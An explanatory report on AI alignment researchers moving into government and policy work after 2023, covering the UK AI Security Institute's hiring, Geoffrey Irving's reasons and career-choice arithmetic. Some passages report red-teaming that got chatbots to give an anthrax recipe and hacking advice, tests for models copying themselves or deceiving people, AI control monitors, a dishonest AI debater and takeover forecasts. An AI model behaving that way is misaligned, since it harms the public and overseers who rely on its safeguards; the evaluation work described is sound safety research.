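# How AI alignment researchers moved into government and governance work after 2023

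## Who moved from alignment research into government, and how many?

Probably between 50 and 120 alignment researchers had entered government by late 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute took more of them than any other employer. Alignment researchers look for training methods and tests that make AI systems more reliably do what their developers and users intend, such as following instructions and refusing to help with crimes. Until 2023 almost all of them worked for AI companies, universities or small nonprofits. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments in Britain, the United States and the European Union began hiring people who understood the technology, and some alignment researchers took jobs in government or at organisations that advise governments.

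### The field before 2023

Alignment research covers several kinds of work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Interpretability researchers study how the inside of a neural network produces its outputs. Other researchers design evaluations, which test whether a model has a dangerous ability or whether its safeguards withstand misuse. A technical safety researcher is someone whose main earlier work was in one of these areas or in closely related machine learning. The term excludes lawyers and political scientists who study AI, although they often work in the same teams.

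In 2022 the equivalent of about 300 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and another 100 on policy and other non-technical work, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online census of the field. The companies that develop the most capable models were important employers. The census estimates that in 2025 Anthropic had 40 safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Most university groups were smaller, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley with ten people, and so were nonprofits such as Redwood Research (ten) and the Alignment Research Center (four). The census lists no government body among the technical employers founded before 2023.

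Governments employed hardly any such people. When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead Britain's new AI taskforce, the technology department had one AI researcher, he recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, advised the Secretary of State on AI policy. A few organisations outside government already worked on AI policy, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (founded in 2018) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington (2019), but the census lists both as non-technical. One respondent to a survey by MATS (2024), a fellowship that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors, was considering governance work because the field seemed to have so little technical knowledge.

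### Where they went

The researchers who moved went to four kinds of employer. One is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises officials on their risks. The UK institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute, part of the Commerce Department, was first called the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a safety unit that does similar work, but the Office also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

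That difference affects what the technical staff can do. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK institute cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model and depends on the labs' goodwill. In August 2026, the EU AI Office gained the power to demand information and, where necessary, access to models.

A researcher at a safety institute might write a set of hacking tasks, run a new model on them and check whether a low score reflects a real limit or a badly designed test. A colleague might try to write prompts that get past the model's safeguards. Some of this work is pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it. In April 2024 the UK institute tested publicly available models on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous action,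 and found that even basic tricks could defeat the safeguards. Its engineers also wrote Inspect, a free software library for running such tests.

Some of the work is closer to policy. Geoffrey Irving, who joined the UK institute from Google DeepMind, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that in his first days officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of promises that AI companies made at an international summit in May 2024. At first he spent about 80% of his advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. He spent the other 20% on everything from the statistics of evaluations to how soon AI will match or exceed human abilities across most work. By the end the proportions had reversed, and he spent most of his time advising research teams across the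 institute.

Technical advisers in executive offices (those of presidents, prime ministers and ministers) read test results and research papers, turn them into briefings, and comment on plans that other officials have drafted. They do little or no research themselves. Jade Leung, who advised the British prime minister on AI, dealt with national security, public services and economic growth, and when she gave up the post in September 2026 the AI minister credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and a programme of "AI Growth Zones", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

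Researchers in legislative offices work for a member or committee of a parliament or the US Congress. They mostly read and explain. For example, they might check whether a bill's definition of a "frontier model" (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) covers the systems its sponsors have in mind, or prepare questions for a hearing. Researchers can enter through a placement fellowship, which puts an expert in a government or legislative office for a fixed term, often with philanthropic funding.

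Policy organisations are think tanks and nonprofits, such as RAND, that try to inform or influence officials from outside government. Their technical staff study questions such as how an inspector could verify a company's claims about a model, write reports and memos, and meet officials to explain the results. People who joined these organisations should therefore be counted separately from those who joined government.

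### Who counts

A person counts as having moved if their main earlier work was technical safety research and they took a working post with one of these four kinds of employer after November 2022. Because the test is based on earlier work, someone who kept doing research inside government still counts, but a lawyer with a technical job title does not. Seats on advisory boards do not count. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the UK institute's board, but he did not leave research to do so.

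Irving easily meets the test. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, and had spent ten years in AI and machine learning before his first government job. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the UK institute in April 2024, where he became a research director and later chief scientist.

Paul Christiano is the clearest American case. He ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical alignment research. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. His official profile, NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), lists his duties as designing and running tests of frontier models for abilities that matter to national security, and advising on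 how to reduce the risks.

Most of the people who moved are less well known. Joseph Bloom worked independently on interpretability and trained with MATS before he joined the UK institute, where he heads the model transparency team, according to an archived MATS page. He counts for the same reason as Irving, although he had never led a team at a lab.

The count excludes Leung and Hogarth, who often appear alongside these researchers, because neither was an alignment researcher. Leung joined the UK institute in October 2023 and became its chief technology officer the following year, but she was a policy specialist who had led the governance team at OpenAI. Hogarth, who chaired the institute from the start, was a technology investor and entrepreneur. Both did a great deal to build the institute and bring researchers into it.

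Rajkumar falls outside the count for a different reason. He was already in government when the others arrived. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that he had been advising the technology department and its predecessor for two years when he left in August 2024, so he started a few months before ChatGPT's release.

### How many people moved

None of the three governments appears to publish a breakdown of its AI staff by earlier career, so any total is an estimate. Surveys of people who trained in alignment research are little help. In a recruitment notice for its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years, with about 80% of alumni working in AI safety or security, which comes to roughly 357 people. In an earlier notice, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at a group of employers that included the UK institute and RAND as well as Anthropic,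 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it gave no separate figure for any of them.

The alumni surveys also don't show how many people went into government. Of the 72 people who answered in 2024, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or the related field of AI control, and 29% did alignment research independently. The first group could include jobs at the UK institute, so these figures don't separate government from the labs. A later survey with 123 respondents, analysed in MATS (2026), recorded government as a type of employer, but the published results leave out its share. They also show 94% of one cohort at safety organisations and 100% of the same cohort at frontier labs, so the categories must overlap or contain errors. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. If one in ten of the 357 had gone into government, that would be about 36 people, but the surveys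 don't confirm that proportion.

Staff numbers at the AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the US institute put a ceiling of about 150 on the number of alignment researchers working in the three bodies at one time. The AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff in 2026. The EU AI Office had over 40 people in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The 2025 census estimates that the US institute had ten staff of all kinds.

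The real figure must be well below the ceiling, because much of this staff came from fields other than alignment research. Most of the EU safety unit has a technical background, "particularly in cybersecurity". In October 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised eight openings, each in a different part of the organisation, including one on the alignment team. Others were for a software engineer to work on chemical and biological risks, an engineering lead to work on how AI influences people, and specialists in cyber and autonomous systems. Many of the people who can do these technical jobs have never worked on alignment.

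For the UK institute, two figures give a rough guide to the share who came from alignment research, though neither measures what people did before they arrived. Alignment and control are two of the seven research areas the institute lists, or 29%. The census counted 50 technical safety researchers there in 2025, about half of the later technical headcount. The shares below for the other two bodies are guesses. The guess is lower for the EU because its body leans towards cybersecurity, and higher for the US because its small team recruited at least one prominent alignment researcher to lead on safety.

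| Body | Staff | Share from alignment research | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 100 | 29–50% | 29–50 |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | 40 | 10–25% | 4–10 |
| US institute | 10 | 30–60% | 3–6 |
| Total at one time | 150 | | 36–66 |

A headcount misses people who have already left. If they add between a fifth and a half, the total rises to between 43 and 99. No count exists of people who moved into executive and legislative offices, but a guess of 5 to 20 brings the total to about 50 to 120. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because the upper UK figure assumes that everyone working on alignment at the UK institute had worked on it before, and some may not have.

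Without the three government bodies and the labs' own policy teams, the census's figure for non-technical safety organisations worldwide is just under 400 people. If 5 to 10% of them had been technical researchers, another 20 to 40 people moved into policy organisations rather than government.

Even the upper figures describe a small group. The census estimated about 600 technical safety staff in 2025, so 36 to 66 people would be 6 to 11% of them. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what they called an intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader noticed that successive versions had kept revising past numbers upwards and suggested that the true total could be 50 to 100% higher, which would reduce the government share to between 3 and 7%. The labs also have few safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*,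 reckoned that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

### Chronology, November 2022 to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Hogarth took charge of Britain's taskforce in June 2023. That November, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Britain turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute. In April 2024 Christiano's appointment became public and Irving started work in London. The Seoul summit followed in May, and the European Commission set up its AI Office the same year. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Britain renamed its institute on 14 February 2025, and the Commerce Department renamed the American one in June. During 2026 Irving left to start an alignment nonprofit, first called Sequent and then Resolution. The EU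 AI Office gained its full enforcement powers in August, and Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The same month, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) reported a plan to move three senior officials from the US institute to the White House. By the start of December 2026 the UK institute had new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who had just published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

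## Why did researchers leave labs and universities for government?

Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher, left Google DeepMind for the UK institute because he thought AI was advancing faster than the research that could make it safe, and that governments could help companies to slow down. He gave these reasons in 2024, and in 2026 he argued that many of the safety researchers still at labs should leave too. Most of the others who went into government don't seem to have published their reasons, so it's unclear how many agreed with him.

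### Irving's reasons for leaving DeepMind

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he was hopeful about many approaches to safety if researchers had enough time. But every existing approach had important theoretical or experimental milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the unsolved problems for years.

Irving described a problem of this kind in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Tom Reed, who had worked with Irving at the UK institute, recorded the interview on 29 June 2026. Some researchers hope to supervise very capable AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides who is right. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, tried the method with people instead of machines. Two debaters argued about the answer to a physics problem in front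 of a judge who didn't know it. Barnes fixed several flaws in the method, but she got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it, and then challenge the honest debater to point it out. The honest debater couldn't, so the false argument looked sound. In 2026 Irving still knew of no good solution, and he thought that other methods that use AI systems to help supervise AI systems could fail in the same way.

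People at the labs are often more optimistic. Irving recalled an argument at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, about whether a model that had learned to behave well would keep doing so as it became more capable. Amodei expected that it would. Irving doubted it, and his later work at DeepMind gave him another reason to. His colleagues there had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Reed suggested that stronger models would carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably. Irving accepted that this might be true but thought it unwise to count on it. A researcher who agrees with Amodei on this has much less reason to leave a lab.

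Irving's other main reason was that too few people were working on coordination, by which he meant helping companies and governments reduce risks together. He thought most people at the labs had good intentions but competition pushed them to put speed before caution. For example, the safest way to train a model might be two to ten times slower than the alternatives. A company that adopted it alone would fall behind, but not if all its competitors adopted it too. A government can push for such an agreement, or for a pause of a few months that gives companies time to use slower methods. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), he said that labs could not easily put safety ahead of economic pressures even if they wanted to, and that with progress so slow he needed to "work on coordination instead".

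He also thought he would make more difference at the UK institute. He wrote that all safety work was short of people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought the institute was the better choice. People considering a move usually consult others with similar views, so their agreement is weak evidence that the choice was right.

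Irving was also uneasy about the side effects of safety work at a lab. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, makes a model better at following instructions, which makes it a better product and can help its developer grow faster. Irving thought the benefits of such work often outweighed the harm from speeding up AI, but he found that argument uncomfortable to live with every day. He said it was a relief to do work he was confident was good overall.

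Commercial pressure and faster product development affect people at companies, so they don't explain why someone would leave a university. Slow progress and the shortage of technical people near policy could matter to both groups. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had been drawn towards governance work by that shortage.

### The policy window of 2023

Governments were also unusually interested in AI safety when these researchers began to move. Political scientists call such a period a policy window, a limited time in which a problem has political attention and governments can adopt new policy. John Kingdon set out the idea in a 1984 book to explain why governments act on some problems and ignore others that look just as serious.

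Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarises Kingdon's theory of three "streams" that usually run separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as one that governments should fix, often after an accident or a crisis. In the policy stream, experts develop proposals, which may wait years before any politician takes an interest. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of leader and shifts in public mood. A window opens when all three come together, and people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to use it to get their proposals onto the agenda. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note that the opportunity is often brief. An expert already in government when a window opens can help write the policy, whereas one who spends the next year looking for a job may arrive after it has closed.

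By 2023, ChatGPT had made the abilities of AI obvious to the public, and two open letters that year presented its risks as a problem for governments. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked for a government moratorium if the labs would not agree, regulators with expertise in AI, and public money for technical safety research. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures from researchers and others.

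The second letter was a single sentence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023), the signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. After that, ministers could hardly dismiss the worry as one held only by the industry's critics.

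On 24 May, nine weeks after the pause letter, British prime minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed, along with disinformation and national security. The executives agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. The taskforce, which later became the UK institute, gave researchers who wanted to work on safety in government somewhere to apply.

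Public alarm doesn't guarantee action. Signé cites research by Thomas Birkland, who found that crises don't automatically open policy windows. Whether one opens depends partly on whether the causes are clear and whether organised groups are ready to press for a response. Later scholars divided Kingdon's window in two, because a proposal can reach the agenda and still fail at the decision stage. In 2023, for example, governments discussed the risks in the pause letter but didn't impose a moratorium, the most ambitious demand of that year. Britain and the United States did set up institutes to test models.

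Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that policy groups had asked for too much during the policy window that opened after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, a California safety bill, SB 1047, had failed and President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger. Leicht thought the safety institutes were the main success of the period. They had built expertise while provoking much less opposition than binding rules, and officials could draw on that expertise when the next window opened. If he is right, the opportunity was too limited for the regulation many advocates wanted, but it still created jobs for technical researchers.

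In his 2024 essay, Irving pointed to the commitments that governments and companies had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits as signs of what the institute could achieve, though he did not use Kingdon's term. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave, he recalled that the room for government action had seemed to shrink after that essay and had then "expanded enormously". He thought 2026 was an especially good time for technical people to work on AI governance, which suggests that those who missed the first window had another chance.

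### How soon superintelligence might arrive

A person's timelines, meaning their beliefs about how soon AI will match or exceed human abilities across most work, can give them reasons both for and against joining government. Someone who expects powerful AI soon has a reason to want governments to act now, but also has less time to become influential in an institution where promotion and decisions are slow.

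In June 2026 Irving thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, was most likely two to three years away. Models were already very good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Irving thought progress was more likely to continue than to stall on tasks that need judgement, such as running a company, though some people expected a stall. He reasoned that labs could spend huge sums on data for those tasks and that their models were getting better at producing it. He accepted that superintelligence might take 10 or 20 years instead, and said he hoped it would.

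Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at the US institute, gave a starker warning that November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and people would be powerless to stop them. A week later, in a podcast interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

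Both forecasts came more than two years after the two men started their government jobs, so they aren't evidence of why either man took his job. Irving's 2024 essay contains no date for superintelligence. His case rested on the gap between progress in safety and in AI as a whole, and someone could worry about that gap whether they expected superintelligence in 5 years or 20.

The forecasts matter more to someone deciding now. Suppose a new official needs 18 months to gain real influence. If superintelligence is ten years away, 85% of that time remains after those 18 months. If it is two and a half years away, only 40% remains, and if it arrives within a year, the official is too late. Even companies that agree to a safety measure need time to carry it out. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thought the labs should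 stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. He thought better security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Anyone who shares his view of the next year would want governments to be pressing for that work already.

How long it takes to gain influence depends heavily on the job. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service post, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior one. Irving entered a small new institute at a senior level, and within days officials wanted his advice on an international agreement. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for starting at the bottom of a large department much more than the case for taking a senior technical post.

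Irving also guessed that fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they agreed, including the heads of the labs, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. An adviser who reached one of them could have an effect quickly. But he admitted that no lab chief executive wanted to hear the argument for slowing down alone, so even advice that reached the right person might change nothing.

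Leicht's assessment of the first window depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If the risks grow steadily, smaller accidents will probably alarm the public before a catastrophe, and advocates can save their strongest demands until those accidents happen. If AI could become very dangerous with little warning, the first window might be the only one. Leicht accepted that his case for patience was weaker for anyone who expected such a sudden change.

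### Should more lab researchers move?

In the June 2026 interview, Reed asked Irving whether safety researchers who stayed at labs were making a mistake. Irving said that many were, mainly because of diminishing returns. One more person adds less where many already work on a problem, so he thought a typical safety researcher at a lab would achieve more in a government or a nonprofit. But he said it would probably be bad if everyone left.

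A simple model makes the argument easier to test. Suppose that L safety researchers work in labs and G work in government, and that the total value of their work is

V = a × ln(L) + b × ln(G)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the weights a and b stand for how much safety work matters in each place. With a logarithm, every doubling of staff adds the same amount of value, so going from 30 people to 60 is worth as much as going from 300 to 600. One extra person in government adds about b/G, and one person fewer in the labs costs about a/L. The move is worth making if b/G is larger than a/L.

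Suppose labs have 600 people, government has 60, and both sides are weighted equally. These numbers are invented, and Irving gave none. One person moving to government increases that side by about 1/60 and shrinks the lab side by about 1/600, so the gain is ten times the loss. The advantage shrinks as more people move and disappears once 270 have moved, leaving 330 on each side. This fits Irving's view that many should leave but not all.

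The result changes with less favourable assumptions. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|
| 600 people in labs, 60 in government, equal weights | 10 |
| Safety work in labs matters three times as much | 3.3 |
| The researcher is half as effective in government | 1.7 |
| Another candidate would have done half as much good in the same government job | 0.8 |

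A figure below 1 means the researcher should stay. Together, the added assumptions reverse the conclusion, although none is extreme or would reverse it alone. If the lab hires a replacement who does half of the researcher's old work, the loss halves and the last figure returns to 1.7, which again favors leaving.

The calculation also assumes that value grows with the logarithm of headcount. If it grows with the square root, returns diminish more slowly and the starting advantage is 3.2 instead of 10. If lab work is also three times as important, moving is barely worthwhile, and anyone who would be half as effective in government should stay. If returns don't diminish at all, because each researcher works on a separate problem of equal importance, the number of people in each place gives no reason to move.

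The headcounts may matter most. The 2025 census of the field counted 85 safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, and 50 at the UK institute. With those figures, if lab and government work matter equally, the gain from a move is only 1.7 times the loss, and the two would be equal after 17 or 18 people had moved. If lab work mattered twice as much, the move would do more harm than good. The lab figure leaves out other companies, and the labs may have grown since. Still, the calculation is "pretty simple", as Irving called it, only if labs have many more safety researchers than governments do.

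How much weight to give each group's work is harder to estimate than the headcounts. One reason to give lab safety staff more weight is that they can change how a model behaves before anyone outside the company uses it. Irving's worry that the same work speeds up AI is a reason to give them less. People who agree on the headcounts could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

### Objections to moving

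Researchers who leave a lab lose access to its best models. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving accepted that some research is easiest inside a company, such as studies that need full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internal workings of the most advanced models. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do was of this sort, and that he was giving up technical research to advise on policy.

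Irving later called this "a bad take". There was far more room for independent research than he had realised, and he partly blamed assumptions he had picked up at AI labs. Lab researchers naturally do the work their access makes easy. He thought this habit, company culture and some groupthink had kept the labs to a narrow range of safety strategies that might not be enough.

His change of mind means that researchers give up less by leaving a lab, but it doesn't show that government is the best place to go. Independent nonprofits can also do research that the labs neglect, and Irving went on to work for a new one, Resolution. In the interview he named some advantages that only a government job offers. Officials can work closely with policymakers and with national security agencies, whose knowledge is essential for judging some risks. They can also get other governments to listen. Irving found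 that foreign officials paid more attention when the UK institute presented its findings together with those of outside groups such as METR, which tests AI models, than when those groups approached them directly. A researcher who would use none of these advantages might do just as well at a nonprofit.

Personal fit can matter more than any general argument. Irving described his own move as a bet that he would enjoy work close to policy, and said that he did. Not everyone would. 80,000 Hours warns that US government jobs often involve long hours, low job security and high turnover, and that good ideas alone don't bring success in Washington. Officials and politicians rely on people they trust, so a technical expert also has to build relationships, explain things clearly and tolerate a culture of networking and status. In the example where lab work is three times as valuable, a researcher who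 was less than 30% as effective in government as in a lab should stay in the lab.

Some researchers believe that their work would stop if they left. Irving said that people tend to see themselves as a "special snowflake", the only person working on a particular line of research. He suggested that they think of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge, who could advise a government on many subjects while the lab covered some of their old work. He offered no evidence of how much the labs would cover, and the amount probably varies. By his own account, the labs do hardly any theoretical work on alignment, so a theorist who left might not be replaced.

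The value of taking a government job also depends on how easily the researcher could be replaced. Irving said that the UK institute found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers. A junior applicant may therefore take a place that someone equally good would have filled. A senior applicant is more likely to do work that would otherwise not happen, so Irving's argument is strongest for senior researchers like himself.

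Party politics is a larger obstacle in the United States than in Britain, where, Leicht observed, the Labour government of 2024 mostly kept the safety commitments of its Conservative predecessor. In the United States, according to 80,000 Hours, being associated with one party, even through a donation, can rule a person out of many jobs when the other is in power. Political appointees usually leave when the White House changes hands, and jobs in Congress are almost always partisan. Career civil servants can stay under either party, but they mostly carry out policy and have less say over its direction. Some people work at think tanks or at contractors such as RAND while their party is out of power. Most federal jobs also require US citizenship, which excludes many researchers.

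A government job also gives people more power to do harm. 80,000 Hours considers this risk higher than in most other governance careers, because governments are powerful and bad policies are hard to reverse. Officials could hold back technology that would have helped people. They could tie AI safety to one political camp, making it easier for the other to dismiss. They could also give the false impression that someone has the risks under control, and a testing institute that cannot block a dangerous model is especially open to that criticism.

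Leicht gives an example of well-intentioned advocacy backfiring. Before 2024, some advocates stressed the danger that AI would help people create pathogens, because it made the risks easy for politicians to picture. Some officials became more alarmed than the evidence justified. When later tests suggested that the models of the time posed limited biological risks, the advocates lost credibility. Technical staff in government can help prevent such mistakes by checking claims before ministers repeat them, but they can also make their own mistakes with a minister's authority behind them. 80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions that could do great damage, build expertise first and take on only what matches their abilities. Staying at a lab also carries risks if Irving is right that safety work there speeds up AI.

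## How did Britain recruit researchers, and did its institute last?

Britain recruited researchers by building a team inside a government department and giving it well-known leaders, early access to new models and a direct line to the prime minister. It paid them far less than the labs did. The institute has lasted through two changes of prime minister and a change of name. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and was still working on alignment. Its access to unreleased models is less secure because companies can refuse it.

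### From one researcher to more than 100

When Ian Hogarth took charge in June 2023, the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. According to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Rajkumar had three years' experience of frontier AI and had paused his PhD to join the department that April. However, he had reportedly served two years by August 2024, which implies an earlier start. If the April date is right, he arrived after ChatGPT's release and may count among the people who moved.

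Hogarth and Rajkumar were hiring by July. Hogarth (2024) recalled in *AI Safety Institute* that one candidate told them they might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving. By September the team included people who had worked at Microsoft and DeepMind, and at three safety research groups: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. Yarin Gal, who ran a machine learning group at Oxford, agreed to become research director. David Krueger, who led a group on deep learning and alignment at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the Bletchley summit that November.

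The taskforce also used outside experts, which let it start work before it had hired a full team. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, helped it assess risks from the next generation of models. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, another nonprofit, joined on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects.

Jade Leung arrived from OpenAI in October. In February 2024 Hogarth announced two more research directors, Irving and Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. Krueger returned to academia and advocacy after six months. Of these five early recruits, only Irving and Krueger clearly came from alignment research.

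Hogarth's "core KPI", or main measure of progress, was the team's combined years of experience with frontier AI.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | – | more than 50 |
| October 2023 | three times the earlier team | 150 |
| January–February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | more than 30 | – |
| 2026 | more than 100 technical staff | – |

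The measure shows that the first recruits weren't all beginners. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged just over seven years each. At the same average, 50 years would mean about seven people and 150 years about twenty. That fits *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023), which reports that the research team had tripled by the end of October. Most of the early growth therefore seems to have come in the eight weeks before Bletchley, and hiring slowed over the winter.

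But one professor with 20 years' experience adds as much to the total as ten people with two years each. The total doesn't show how many of those years were spent on safety research, how much time each person gave the institute, or what the team achieved. It also rises when nobody joins, because existing members gain experience. In two months, 23 people gain almost four years between them, about a fifth of the increase from 150 to 168.

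Published headcounts for the AI Security Institute seem to conflict. In 2026 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put its total staff at "roughly 100 employees". The newspaper's figure probably covers only technical staff or is loosely rounded, since the institute should know its own staff numbers better. The 2025 census figure of 50 is lower because it covers only safety researchers.

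### What made the hiring possible

The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, wanted Britain to set up a state AI laboratory with unusual freedom to hire. *Tony Blair Institute AI Safety Work* says that a technical expert, perhaps the head of a leading lab, should run it, and that a "business-as-usual public lab" would fail.

The taskforce was a compromise between that idea and an ordinary government team. Hogarth came from outside the civil service and reported jointly to the prime minister and the Secretary of State. His first director, Ollie Ilott, was a civil servant who had run the prime minister's domestic private office and had a reputation for building good teams. But the taskforce remained part of the technology department. The Treasury controlled its spending in the usual way, and its staff had to follow the department's rules on conflicts of interest and on the jobs they could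 take after leaving.

Researchers benefited from being close to Downing Street. The prime minister announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce deep access to their models, and his office's data science team helped supply computing power. Hogarth wanted researchers in government to have the same resources they would have at a lab. They still had much less computing power than the largest companies, but by 2026 the institute had priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

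The institute also recruited people who couldn't or wouldn't become ordinary civil servants. Gal kept his post at Oxford while working as research director, and Krueger could help for six months without giving up his academic career. People of most nationalities could apply. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. By 2026 he was leading its red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems.

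Pay was the weakest part of the offer. Staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times. That is high for the civil service, but many of them had turned down packages worth several million dollars at AI companies. Some staff described the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they accepted the lower pay because they expected to stay only temporarily.

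An institute that cannot match the labs' pay depends more on its reputation to recruit. Hogarth advertised for staff by naming the research directors and inviting anyone who wanted to work with them to apply. Irving's arrival probably helped with later hires, but nobody has measured how much or separated its effect from those of model access and public interest in AI.

Working conditions seem to have improved once the institute had results to show. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving called working there his favourite job so far and wrote that much of the friction with government had eased. When the institute used its freedom to produce something useful, officials tended to allow it more freedom. He wrote this while encouraging others to apply, so he had a reason to stress the good parts.

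### What the technical staff did

In February 2024 Hogarth listed four areas of testing. Staff working on misuse measured how much a model could help someone carry out a cyber attack or make a chemical or biological weapon. Those working on autonomous systems checked whether a model could copy itself, deceive people or create a more powerful model. Others studied the effects of AI on individuals and society, and still others tried to get past the safeguards developers had built into their models.

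Safeguards testing can be simple. In one session that The New York Times described, four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute passes such results to the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses and report back.

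Irving explained that a team's methods depend on how well people understand the risk. Developers broadly agree on how criminals might misuse a model and have built defences, which the institute can attack directly. There is much less agreement about whether people could lose control of an AI system. When the institute began to study AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it has the wrong goals, no developer was using such defences. The institute's researchers had to design a defence themselves, with one group building it and another trying to defeat it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors for this purpose. Irving thought alignment was even harder to study.

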